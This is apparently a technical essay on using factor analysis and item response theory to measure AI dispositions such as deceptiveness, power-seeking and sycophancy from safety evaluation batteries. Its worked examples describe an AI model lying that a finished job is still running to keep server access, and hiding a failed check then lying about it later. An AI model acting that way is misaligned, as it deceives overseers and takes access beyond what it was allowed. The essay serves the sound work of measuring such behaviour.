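A pure indicator of one disposition also helps evaluators find the loadings on the other. Cui and Xu prove that evaluators can find the loadings on a factor, up to a common multiplier, if they know m − 1 suitable indicators that don't depend on it. In the example, knowing that permissions is pure is enough to show that the deceptiveness loadings of trading, coding and audit are in the ratio 8:7:4. Knowing only that trading is pure isn't enough to find this ratio. Evaluators who care only about deceptiveness therefore still need good measures of whatever they want to distinguish it from.

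With two correlated factors, an indicator that leaves out one factor is a pure indicator of the other. With three or more, zero loadings can fix the axes without any pure indicators. Suppose a battery also covers sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Two evaluations could reflect deceptiveness and power-seeking, two deceptiveness and sycophancy, and two power-seeking and sycophancy. Each disposition would then be left out of two evaluations, which meets Cui and Xu's requirement of m − 1 for m factors. The two evaluations in each pair must also reflect their two dispositions in different proportions from each other. If any disposition is left out of fewer than m − 1 indicators, extra zeros elsewhere can't make up for it.

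### How many indicators in total

Besides fixing the axes, evaluators must work out how much of each score's variance comes from the factors and how much is unique. In 1956 the statisticians T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin published a sufficient condition for this. *When it counts* (Frühwirth-Schnatter, Hosszejni and Lopes, 2023) calls it the row-deletion property. It requires that, whichever indicator is removed, the rest can still form two separate groups, each with loadings of rank m. A group of m indicators has rank m if they reflect the m factors differently enough to tell them all apart.

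With m factors, each of the two groups needs at least m indicators, so the minimum including the removed indicator is 2m + 1. For one factor, the minimum is three and each group is a single indicator with a nonzero loading, which is the three-indicator rule. The earlier formula, r₁₂r₁₃ / r₂₃, gives the first indicator's shared variance by using the other two indicators as the groups.

For two factors, each group is a pair. To find the shared variance of the audit evaluation, the evaluators could pair trading with permissions and coding with computing. Audit correlates at 0.44 with trading, 0.385 with coding, 0.30 with permissions and 0.25 with computing. The correlations between the two pairs go in the denominator:

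0.56 × 0.30 − 0.20 × 0.21 = 0.126

The numerator combines them with audit's own correlations:

0.385 × (0.30 × 0.44 − 0.20 × 0.30) + 0.25 × (0.56 × 0.30 − 0.21 × 0.44) = 0.0466

The result is 0.0466 / 0.126 = 0.37. The true loadings give the same value, 0.4² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.37. The calculation works even if no evaluation is pure, but each pair must distinguish the two factors, since otherwise the denominator would be zero.

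Having 2m + 1 indicators doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. Suppose three evaluations reflect only deceptiveness, two reflect only power-seeking, and the dispositions are unrelated. If the evaluators remove one of the power-seeking evaluations, only one remains, so they can't form two groups that both reflect power-seeking.

The Ledermann bound applies the counting rule to several factors. With p indicators and m factors, there must be at least as many equations, p(p + 1)/2, as unknowns. The unknowns are the pm loadings and p unique variances, minus the m(m − 1)/2 values that rotation makes arbitrary when the factors are uncorrelated.

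| Factors | Minimum for Anderson and Rubin's condition | Minimum under the Ledermann bound | Number actually enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

The last column allows for exceptions at special values and ignores rotation. Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* that six indicators and three factors give 21 equations for 21 unknowns but two different solutions. The mathematicians Wilson and Worcester had found this in 1939. With four or more factors, Anderson and Rubin's condition requires more indicators than necessary.

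Evaluators can therefore use fewer pure indicators if they use more indicators in total. Under the two-indicator rule, two related dispositions need four indicators if all are pure, or five if only one indicator of each disposition is pure and the rest are mixed. Three dispositions need six or seven, respectively. The extra evaluation is worth adding if pure ones are hard to write, but the mixed evaluations must reflect the dispositions in clearly different proportions.

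### Mixed indicators in the right pattern

Many indicators reflect some of the dispositions in a battery but not all, so many of their loadings are zero. Statisticians call such loadings sparse. Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues give a counting rule for sparse loadings. Each disposition needs at least three indicators that reflect it, each pair needs at least five that reflect one or both, each set of three needs at least seven that reflect one or more, and so on.

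The rule is sufficient, except at special values, if evaluators can order the indicators so that each factor first appears at a different indicator. The first indicator that reflects any factor must then be pure, because two factors can't first appear together. One pure indicator in the whole battery can therefore be enough. But the rule assumes that factors are uncorrelated, and dispositions such as deceptiveness and power-seeking probably correlate.

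Sturma and colleagues also assume uncorrelated factors, but can confirm identification in cases that Anderson and Rubin's condition misses. One of their examples has three factors and six indicators. Applied to dispositions, it could look like this:

| Evaluation | Deceptiveness | Power-seeking | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | | |
| B | Yes | Yes | |
| C | | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | | Yes |
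| E | | Yes | |
| F | | | Yes |

There are only six indicators, and three of them (B, C and D) each measure two dispositions. Deceptiveness is the only disposition that any two of A, B and D share, so the ordinary three-indicator formula gives their loadings on it. The same formula works for power-seeking with B, C and E, and for sycophancy with C, D and F. The mixed indicators don't prevent this because no two of them share more than one disposition.

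Sturma and colleagues' general method, the matching criterion, solves for one factor at a time and then sets it aside, so an indicator that reflects two factors can serve as a pure indicator of the second once the first is known. They counted every pattern of zero loadings for up to nine indicators and four factors, treating patterns that differ only in labelling as the same. Anderson and Rubin's condition confirms identification for 16,104 of the 64,166 patterns, and the matching criterion confirms it for 20,951.

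One of their results could serve as a design rule. The battery is identified if evaluators can order the dispositions so that each has at least three indicators, two of which don't reflect any later disposition. This again requires the dispositions to be unrelated.

### Finding pure indicators without knowing the factors

These results assume that evaluators know which loadings are zero. Researchers in causal discovery, who infer causes from data, try to infer the zero loadings as well. A 2003 method by Silva and colleagues assumed that each unobserved cause had at least three pure indicators in the data. They later called this assumption strong and "generally untestable", and their 2006 method doesn't need it. The 2006 method still looks for groups of pure indicators and discards the rest, so it may miss a disposition that has too few pure indicators.

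*Causal Structure Recovery with Latent Variables under Milder Distributional and Graphical Assumptions* (Li, Zhang and Liu, 2024) describes later methods that need fewer pure indicators. Some need only two per factor, provided the noise in the scores is not normally distributed. Such scores contain information beyond their correlations, and this information can replace the third indicator. Li, Zhang and Liu's own methods need one pure indicator per factor or none, but every factor must have at least one pair of indicators that reflect no other factor, though one of the pair may influence the other. These methods also restrict how the factors and indicators connect, and the version without pure indicators needs some of the noise to be non-normal.

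If one indicator influences another, a method that mistakes the pair for a pure one can infer two dispositions when there is only one. In Li, Zhang and Liu's example, from depression questionnaires, depression causes both insomnia and poor concentration, and insomnia also makes concentration worse. The same could happen in a multi-stage evaluation of AI agents. A model that hides a failed check at one stage may have to lie about it at the next, so the deception scores for the two stages would be related even among equally deceptive models.

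Methods still commonly require at least three pure indicators per factor, each reflecting that factor alone. One of the main methods in *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) makes this assumption.

### Testing for purity

The tetrad products described earlier provide a test. All three products are equal when there are four pure indicators of one disposition, but only two are equal when there are two pure indicators for each of two related dispositions.

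Silva and colleagues point out that the test cannot distinguish four pure indicators of one factor from three of one factor and one of another, because both give three equal products. For example, trading, coding and sales correlate with permissions at 0.24, 0.21 and 0.18, and all three products come to 0.101. The permissions evaluation would pass as a weak indicator of deceptiveness, with a loading of 0.3, although it measures only power-seeking. The audit evaluation would also pass if tested with the same three evaluations, with a loading of 0.55.

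To expose the audit evaluation, the evaluators need another indicator of power-seeking. With trading, coding, audit and permissions, the products are:

- Trading with coding, and audit with permissions: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- Trading with audit, and coding with permissions: 0.44 × 0.21 = 0.092
- Trading with permissions, and coding with audit: 0.24 × 0.385 = 0.092

The first is too large, so audit and permissions must share something besides deceptiveness. Audit isn't a pure indicator of power-seeking either. If it were, the three products from audit, permissions, computing and trading would be equal, but one is 0.132 and the other two are 0.060. When the evaluators drop audit, the remaining four evaluations fit two pairs of pure indicators.

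Evaluators who drop indicators one by one until the test passes may end up with a set that passes by chance, so they should check the result on AI models they didn't use to choose it. If every evaluation of deceptiveness also measured capability in proportion to its loading, the products would stay equal and the test wouldn't identify any indicator to drop, as with the shared judge earlier.

The test also assumes that scores vary linearly with the disposition. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) warns that the classical test can give wrong answers when the relationship is nonlinear. A set of pure indicators might then fail the test.

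### Pure but too narrow

The easiest way to pass a purity test is to write several versions of the same evaluation. The psychologists Todd Little, Ulman Lindenberger and John Nesselroade argued against this in 1999, because indicators that agree closely may cover only a small part of what researchers want to measure.

Suppose three evaluations are variations on the trading scenario. Each has a loading of 0.5 on deceptiveness and 0.8 on a specific tendency to lie about trades. Each pair correlates at 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89, and a one-factor model gives each evaluation a loading of 0.94. But the average of the three scores correlates with deceptiveness at only 0.52. A fourth variation wouldn't reveal the problem, because all the tetrad products would still be equal.

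Now suppose the three evaluations cover trading, medical advice and software, again with loadings of 0.5 on deceptiveness, but have nothing else in common. The peculiarities of the three settings partly cancel out in the average, so it correlates at 0.71 with deceptiveness, even though the evaluations correlate with each other at only 0.25 and look much worse.

Varying the evaluations makes it more likely that other dispositions affect some of the scores. But evaluators can vary the setting, the victim and the type of lie while making sure that no second disposition would produce the same behaviour across several evaluations. The low correlations in the varied set are then a reason to add more varied evaluations rather than replace the existing ones with near-copies.

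### Propensities with an ideal range

In the factor model, a higher value of the disposition always pushes a score in the same direction. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that many propensities don't work like this, because both too much and too little can cause failure. One of their questions offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. A model that is too risk-averse would take the $10, and a reckless one would try for the $500.

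In their statistical model, θ is an AI model's propensity on a scale that runs from about −3 to +3, and each question has an ideal range from bₗ to bᵤ. The probability of a correct answer is

P = A × σ(a(θ − bₗ)) × σ(a(bᵤ − θ))

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the first σ term is small when θ is too low and the second is small when θ is too high. The slope a controls how sharp the limits are, and A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the range. The slope gets steeper for narrow ranges, which keeps the probability close to 0.5 at the limits. If one limit is infinite, the formula becomes a standard model for measuring ability.

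If the range is −2 to 2 and the basic slope is 1, a model at 0 always succeeds, a model at 2 succeeds 54 per cent of the time, and a model at 3 or −3 succeeds 17 per cent of the time. Among equal numbers of models at −3, 0 and 3, success would have zero correlation with the propensity. Factor analysis would therefore give the question a loading of zero, even though the question is perfectly pure in that only the propensity affects success.

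Romero-Alvarado and colleagues avoid the problem because they don't infer loadings from correlations. GPT-4.1 uses a written scale for the propensity, called a rubric, to estimate each question's ideal range. The researchers then find the value of θ that best explains one AI model's answers to about 250 questions. The three-indicator rule doesn't apply, because the rubric supplies what evaluators would otherwise work out from several indicators. But the calculation has only one θ, so it attributes every systematic influence on the answers to that propensity. The indicators must therefore be pure, which the method assumes.

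They tested the method on four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, which means giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. They instructed twelve AI models to adopt seven levels of each. The correlation between the instructed and estimated levels was at least 0.9 in most cases, though it was only 0.12 for one model's introversion. This is good evidence that answers to the questions depend on the intended propensity. For the questions to be pure, the answers would also have to stay the same when the models were given instructions about the other three propensities.

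The estimates also slightly improved predictions of success on other tasks. One was a set of 360 questions, half of which couldn't be answered from the accompanying text. Adding ultracrepidarianism to 18 measures of the capabilities the questions require raised the average AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.69. Adding the other three propensities brought no further gain, which suggests that they had little to do with this task. On benchmarks not used to train the predictor, including propensities raised the AUROC by 0.019.

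### Twenty-eight propensities, each with its own questions

Romero and colleagues extended the approach to 28 propensities in October 2026. They used GPT-4o to write 8,376 multiple-choice questions, with ten contexts for each propensity, such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Varying the contexts partly protects against near-copies. Each question has a correct option, one that expresses the propensity, and one that is wrong for an unrelated reason.

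Half of the questions penalise too much of the propensity and the other half penalise too little, so no question has an ideal range with limits on both sides. As the propensity increases, the success rate on each half moves in one direction. The total success rate doesn't, because a model at either extreme would fail about half of the questions. A factor analysis that uses the battery should therefore score the halves separately.

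Romero and colleagues say the questions have "specificity by construction", meaning that each should be sensitive to only one propensity. To check the questions, GPT-5.1 estimated the ideal range for each without seeing the intended range. Both limits of its estimate matched the intended range exactly for 30.5 per cent of questions and were within one level for 83.2 per cent. But GPT-5.1 used only the rubric for the propensity each question was meant to measure. The agreement therefore shows how well the questions match their own scales, not whether they also reflect the other 27 propensities.

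Some questions may measure more than one disposition. In an example from the rubric for cooperativeness, an AI anaesthetist can either share a patient's heart rate with an AI surgeon or refuse in order to stay independent, which lets the patient die. A model that refused might be very uncooperative, but it might also care little about the patient. The battery has separate scales for altruism, benevolence and psychopathy, and any of these traits could affect the answer. The rubric defines strong uncooperativeness partly by stakes this high, so the most extreme questions may be the least pure.

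Rating every question on the other 27 rubrics would take about 226,000 more ratings. A pure question would have a limited range on its own rubric and an unlimited range on all the others, meaning that no level of the other propensities would change the answer. These ratings would only be judgements about the text, but a direct test could instruct models to be more or less altruistic and check whether their estimated cooperativeness changes.

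## What happens when an indicator reflects several dispositions

An evaluation that reflects two dispositions can make them look related when they aren't. If every evaluation of one disposition also reflects the other in the same proportion, a model that assumes each evaluation reflects only one disposition will fit the data perfectly, even though it is wrong. Evaluators can estimate the second influence on an evaluation when they can identify both dispositions from other indicators that each reflect only one. In AI evaluations, the second influence is probably most often capability, which is hard to control for safely because it may be related to the disposition being measured.

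### Two dispositions in one score

Suppose that in one evaluation in a battery, an administrator asks an AI model whether it still needs access to a server. The model has finished its job but answers that the job is still running. The lie may show deceptiveness, because the model misled someone, or power-seeking, because it kept access it had no use for. It may also show both. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a misleading answer can have more than one explanation at once.

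With two factors, the equation for a score becomes

x = λ₁D + λ₂P + e

where D is deceptiveness and P is power-seeking. If the server evaluation is meant to measure deceptiveness, λ₂ is its cross-loading. Let the loadings be 0.5 and 0.4. A model one standard deviation above average in deceptiveness, with average power-seeking, has an expected score of 0.5. So does a model with average deceptiveness that is 1.25 standard deviations above average in power-seeking.

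With two correlated factors, a loading is not the same as a correlation. If the dispositions correlate at 0.5, the server evaluation correlates with deceptiveness at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, although its loading on deceptiveness is 0.5.

The equation also assumes that the two influences are additive. If a model lies about the server only when it is both willing to deceive and keen to keep its access, a high level of one can't make up for a low level of the other, and the equation is only an approximation.

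### When every deception evaluation is impure

Suppose a battery has three evaluations of deceptiveness and three of power-seeking, and the two dispositions are unrelated. In all three deceptiveness evaluations, the model can gain resources or access by lying, so each loads 0.7 on deceptiveness and 0.3 on power-seeking. The power-seeking evaluations each load 0.7 on power-seeking and 0 on deceptiveness.

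| Evaluations compared | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two of deceptiveness | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Two of power-seeking | 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.49 |
| One of each | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |

Analysts who assume no cross-loadings will calculate loadings of √0.58 ≈ 0.76 for the deception evaluations and 0.70 for the others, and a correlation between the factors of 0.21 / (0.76 × 0.70) ≈ 0.39. These values reproduce all 15 correlations exactly, so no test of fit can show that the true correlation between the factors is zero.

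The factor labelled deceptiveness combines deceptiveness, with a weight of 0.92, and power-seeking, with a weight of 0.39. This is the rotation problem again. An indicator that reflects only deceptiveness would solve it, but the battery doesn't include one.

The error grows quickly if the power-seeking evaluations are impure too, for example because models can gain power in them by lying.

| Size of cross-loadings | Reported correlation, deception evaluations impure | Reported correlation, both kinds impure |
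|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.95 |

The same error can mislead a developer about the effect of training. If training lowered power-seeking by one standard deviation but did not change deceptiveness, scores on all three deception evaluations would fall by 0.3 on average, and the developer would conclude that the model had become more honest.

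Small cross-loadings can also create a general factor. Suppose there are three unrelated dispositions, and the evaluations for each load 0.7 on it and 0.2 on the other two. An analysis that omits the cross-loadings will estimate a correlation of 0.56 between every pair of dispositions. A single "general tendency to misbehave", with a loading of 0.75 for each disposition, would account for these correlations perfectly, even though no such tendency exists.

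Psychologists have found signs of this bias in real questionnaires. *Are Higher-Order Constructs in Evolutionary Psychology Attributable to Omitted Cross-Loading Bias?* (Richardson, Bates and colleagues, 2025) analysed how about 1,800 American adults described their own personalities. When every item could load on all five traits, 35 cross-loadings were larger than 0.10. Setting the cross-loadings to zero made every correlation between traits stronger, and at least doubled two of them.

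Richardson and colleagues also cite a study of emotional intelligence in which self-control and sociability correlated at 0.667 without cross-loadings and 0.116 with them. The analysis without cross-loadings fit poorly, which was a sign of a possible problem. Its comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.843, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is a common threshold. In earlier work by Richardson's group, an analysis without cross-loadings fit well, with a CFI of 0.97, but put the correlation between planning and people's relationships with their parents at 0.259, compared with 0.078 when cross-loadings were allowed. These two correlations come from different samples, so cross-loadings may not explain the whole difference.

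### One stray cross-loading

A single impure evaluation is easier to find. Suppose only the third deception evaluation loads 0.3 on power-seeking, and the other two are pure. All three correlate with each other at 0.49, so they appear to have equal loadings on deception. In a model without cross-loadings, they should therefore correlate equally with the power-seeking evaluations. But the two pure ones correlate with them at 0 and the third at 0.21. No correlation between the factors can match both numbers, so the model does not fit.

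A correlation of 0.21 can be distinguished from chance if 134 AI models took the tests, but not if only 24 did.

Statistical software can point to a missing loading with a modification index, which estimates how much the fit would improve if the analyst estimated that loading instead of fixing it at zero. Richardson and colleagues warn that adding cross-loadings this way tends to fit the peculiarities of one sample.

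The evaluation that fits the model poorly may also not be the impure one. If two of three deception evaluations also measure power-seeking and the third measures only deceptiveness, the third is the one that fits poorly. Giving it a cross-loading of −0.30 on power-seeking produces a perfect fit, so an analyst might discard the only pure measure of deceptiveness in the battery.

### Adding mixed indicators to an identified battery

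Mixed indicators are harmless when a battery already has enough pure ones. Brunner's *Rules for Parameter Identifiability* calls this the cross-over rule. If a model is already identified and has at least one pure indicator for each factor, analysts can add any number of new indicators, each reflecting any or all of the existing factors, without losing identification. The new indicators' errors may be related to each other but not to the errors of the old indicators. One new judge could therefore grade all the mixed evaluations, as long as that judge's errors are unrelated to errors in the old scores.

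The four pure evaluations used earlier, for two dispositions that correlate at 0.5, meet these conditions. Suppose the server evaluation correlates at 0.56 with trading, which loads 0.8 on deceptiveness, and at 0.39 with permissions, which loads 0.6 on power-seeking. Dividing each correlation by the pure evaluation's loading gives the server evaluation's correlations with the dispositions themselves:

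- With deceptiveness: 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.70 = λ₁ + 0.5λ₂
- With power-seeking: 0.39 / 0.6 = 0.65 = λ₂ + 0.5λ₁

Solving the two equations gives λ₁ = (0.70 − 0.5 × 0.65) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.5, and therefore λ₂ = 0.4.

The calculation is less reliable when the dispositions are closely related, because it divides by one minus the square of their correlation. An error of 0.05 in the correlation with trading changes λ₁ by 0.08 when the dispositions correlate at 0.5, and by 0.33 when they correlate at 0.9. If deceptive models are nearly always power-seeking too, evaluators can hardly tell which disposition caused the lie.

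### Four remedies and what they cost

Few batteries have indicators that are certainly pure, meaning that each reflects only one disposition. *An Illustration of the Exploratory Structural Equation Modeling (ESEM) Framework* describes even questionnaire items as rarely pure, and scenarios for AI agents are much more complicated. Analysts can relax the assumption of purity in several ways.

Exploratory structural equation modelling (ESEM) lets every indicator load on every factor. Because many rotations of the factors then fit the data equally well, analysts usually specify which loadings they expect to be small. *Exploratory Structural Equation Modeling* explains that target rotation allows these cross-loadings but keeps them as close to zero as possible. Richardson and colleagues cite simulations in which ESEM recovered the correct correlations between factors whether or not there were cross-loadings.

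However, ESEM with target rotation would not help with the three equally impure deception evaluations. A solution with no cross-loadings and a factor correlation of 0.39 fits perfectly, so target rotation would produce that solution. ESEM is useful when some indicators are purer than others. It also estimates many more loadings, which is a serious drawback when there are only a few dozen AI models.

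Bengt Muthén and Tihomir Asparouhov proposed a Bayesian alternative in 2012 that gives each cross-loading a prior centred on zero with a small variance. A variance of 0.01, for example, expresses 95 per cent confidence that a cross-loading is between about −0.2 and 0.2. The data can move the estimate away from zero, but the prior will make a true value of 0.3 look too small unless the sample is large. With equally impure evaluations, all rotations fit the data equally well, so the prior favours the one without cross-loadings, and the reported correlation is again close to 0.39.

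A bifactor model has one general factor behind all the indicators and a specific factor for each group of indicators, and it normally assumes that these factors are all unrelated. In the example, a version with power-seeking as the general factor and a specific factor for only the deception evaluations would return the true loadings of 0.7 and 0.3. But it would do so only because it assumes that the two dispositions are unrelated, and the evaluators wanted to find out whether they are related.

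Bifactor models also tend to fit well whether or not the general factor means anything. In the personality data, adding a general factor to the ESEM analysis raised the CFI from 0.969 to 0.981. Yet three of the four neuroticism items loaded below 0.20 on it, and the number of cross-loadings rose by one instead of falling. The bifactor model doesn't remove the original problem either. According to *What are the consequences of ignoring cross-loadings in bifactor models?* (Ximénez, Revuelta and Castañeda, 2022), analysts who use it commonly assume that all cross-loadings are zero.

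The simplest remedy is to drop any indicator that reflects more than one disposition. This works if enough single-disposition indicators remain, but it can remove behaviour that evaluators care about. A lie to keep access to a server may be more worrying than a lie about a sale because it combines two dispositions. Some indicators are mixed by design. In *Psychometric properties of the self-reflection and insight scale (revised)*, one item loaded 0.40 and 0.47 on two factors that were almost unrelated, as theory had predicted. In such cases it is better to keep the item and estimate both loadings.

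None of these methods replaces a pure indicator. For the battery with three impure deception evaluations, adding a scenario in which a model can lie but cannot gain power would help more than any change to the analysis. Its results would correlate at 0.49 with those of the other deception evaluations and at zero with those of the power-seeking ones.

### Capability as a second cause

Almost every evaluation takes some skill, so capability can affect scores meant to measure different dispositions. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability. They scored 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used the first principal component, which captured about 71 per cent of the variance, as a capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this capability score and each safety benchmark, where higher scores meant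 safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answering questions about social groups when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the text doesn't give the answer | −0.37 |
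| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. They used the term "safetywashing" to describe how a developer could raise these scores by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety.

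They were less concerned about negative correlations, since developers can't improve those scores just by making models more capable. For inferring a disposition, though, a correlation of −0.67 is as much of a problem as one of 0.67. Sycophancy may really increase with capability, or more capable models may simply be better at working out what the user wants to hear.

TruthfulQA has a related ambiguity, because a model may give a false answer out of ignorance or dishonesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked each model about a fact several times in neutral terms to establish its belief, then gave it a reason to say something else, such as a role in which the truth would be embarrassing. They counted a model as accurate if its belief was true, and as lying if its statement under pressure contradicted that belief.

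Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to score higher on accuracy (rank correlation 0.87) but lower on honesty (−0.60). This is strong evidence that accuracy can't be used to measure honesty.

The honesty score may still depend on capability. It is one minus the share of examples in which a model lies, and an example doesn't count as a lie if the model has no consistent belief. Ren and colleagues found that larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in 50 per cent of examples and lies in 60 per cent of those, while a large model has one in 90 per cent and lies in 50 per cent of those. The large model looks less honest because it lies in 45 per cent of all examples and the small one in 30 per cent, even though the large model lies less often when it has a consistent belief. This could explain some of the −0.60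 correlation, and counting only examples with consistent beliefs would remove the effect.

Later studies found that the link between safety scores and capability varies. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a widely used rating of general ability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that the correlation can depend on how researchers score the same answers. In R-Judge, AI models decide whether records of other agents' behaviour are unsafe. Across 20 models, the correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.71 for average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 for accuracy on safe records alone. The correlation for safe records alone had been 0.85 among the first nine models, so small samples can be very misleading.

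Scoring rules can also reward incompetence. AgentHarm, another benchmark in the study, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models despite being among the weakest on a test of scientific knowledge. Mistral Nemo was slightly weaker on that test but had one of the worst AgentHarm scores, so lack of skill explains at most part of Llama's score.

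Desai and colleagues show how a single benchmark can measure the wrong thing. A typical question in the bias benchmark BBQ describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only measure of bias that developers report for new commercial models.

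### Factors that follow model size

A factor can mostly reflect capability even when analysts didn't include a measure of capability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and language problems. These subtasks measure capabilities, not dispositions, but the same thing could happen in a battery of safety tests.

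In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the five explained. It had a larger loading than any other factor on 15 of the 19 subtasks. A model's size (its number of adjustable parameters) accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in this factor, and Kearns concludes that the factor was a proxy for size. Removing the effect of size from the scores lowered their average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

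Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model", which makes each factor depend on size:

F = w log n + u

Here n is the number of parameters, w is how strongly the factor depends on size, and u is the part of the factor that size doesn't explain. The factors affect the scores in the usual way, after a transformation that allows for scores rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as models grow. The table compares this factor model with a version that uses the same transformation but ignores size.

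| Version | CFI | RMSEA | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without size | 0.984 | 0.062 | 222,038 | 222,703 |
| With size | 0.978 | 0.068 | 218,743 | 219,439 |

Lower values are better for RMSEA, which measures misfit, and for AIC and BIC, which balance fit against the number of unknowns. Including size improved AIC and BIC but made CFI and RMSEA slightly worse. The model also predicted scores on subtasks left out of the analysis with a lower average error than a method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

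Kearns argues that including size shows the dominant factor to be an illusion, but transforming the scores, rather than including size, seems to have broken up that factor. The three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the explained variance with size included, and 41, 37 and 14 per cent without it, so no single factor dominated in either version. The sample also contains less independent evidence than the number of models suggests, since an earlier study of the same leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591, partly by removing redundant ones.

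A factor that correlates with model size may still measure something other than size. If larger models reason better, a factor that measures reasoning will correlate with size, and so will one that measures a disposition that changes as models grow.

### When removing capability removes the disposition

A common response to these problems is to regress capability out, which means predicting each safety score from capability and keeping only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. This is right if capability affects the score directly, but wrong if more capable models really have more of the disposition. The correlations can be identical in both cases, as in this invented example with two evaluations of deceptiveness.

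| | Capable models are more deceptive | The evaluations take skill |
|---|---|---|
| Each evaluation's loading on deceptiveness | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Each evaluation's loading on capability | 0 | 0.42 |
| Correlation between deceptiveness and capability | 0.6 | 0 |
| Correlation between the evaluations | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Correlation of each evaluation with capability | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Regressing out capability lowers the correlation between the evaluations from 0.49 to 0.38 in both columns. If scores on the evaluations depend partly on skill, the regression removes that influence, and the remaining correlation reflects deceptiveness. But it discards 36 per cent of the real variance in deceptiveness if more capable models are more deceptive.

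The effect on a single system can be worse. Suppose more capable models tend to be more deceptive, and a new system is two standard deviations above average in capability and one above average in deceptiveness. Its expected score on each evaluation is 0.70, but the score predicted from its capability is 0.84. Adjusting for capability leaves a score of −0.14, which makes the system look less deceptive than average. It is less deceptive than other systems of similar capability, but the harm to the people it deceives depends on its overall deceptiveness, which is above average.

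Desai and colleagues suggest that future studies remove the first principal component of all the benchmark scores to control for general ability. If many of the benchmarks measure safety, this could also remove any disposition those benchmarks all reflect, because their scores help determine the component. Adjusting for a score based only on separate capability tests avoids this, but may remove too little of the effect of ability. Wang and colleagues adjusted for two knowledge tests, which they point out don't measure planning or tool use. Any effect of those skills that the knowledge tests don't account for would remain in the adjusted scores.

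An evaluation of deceptiveness that requires almost no skill would help distinguish the two explanations. With a loading of 0.7 on deceptiveness, its correlation with capability would be 0.42 if capable models were more deceptive, and zero if the other evaluations merely required skill. Evaluators could then include capability as a factor with its own tests and estimate each mixed evaluation's loading on it, as the cross-over rule allows. This keeps the correlation between capability and deceptiveness in the results instead of assuming that it is an error.

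## Eight safety benchmarks checked against the rules

A published set of eight safety benchmarks measures one factor well and two poorly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, an August 2026 study by independent researchers and the UK AI Security Institute, found that three factors account for most of the differences between AI models on these benchmarks. Four benchmarks reflect a factor the researchers call refusal strictness. The other two factors, truthfulness and contextual harm, have only two benchmarks each. Truthfulness is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.

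### From single answers to factors

The researchers put 5,255 questions to up to 192 AI models and analysed the answers in two steps. They first gave each model one score per benchmark, using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The probability that a model gives the answer a benchmark rewards is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's "ability" on that benchmark, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates models. As before, σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For a question with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, the probability is 12 per cent for a model with an ability of 0, 50 per cent for an ability of 1 and 88 per cent for an ability of 2.

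Unlike a pass rate, θ gives more weight to questions that separate models well and stretches small differences near the top of the scale. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to six safety benchmarks. On one of them, models that passed 95.7 and 99.9 per cent of the questions could be nearly five units apart in θ.

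The second step was a factor analysis of the eight abilities, using the 134 models with a valid score on every question. Every benchmark could load on every factor, and the factors could correlate.

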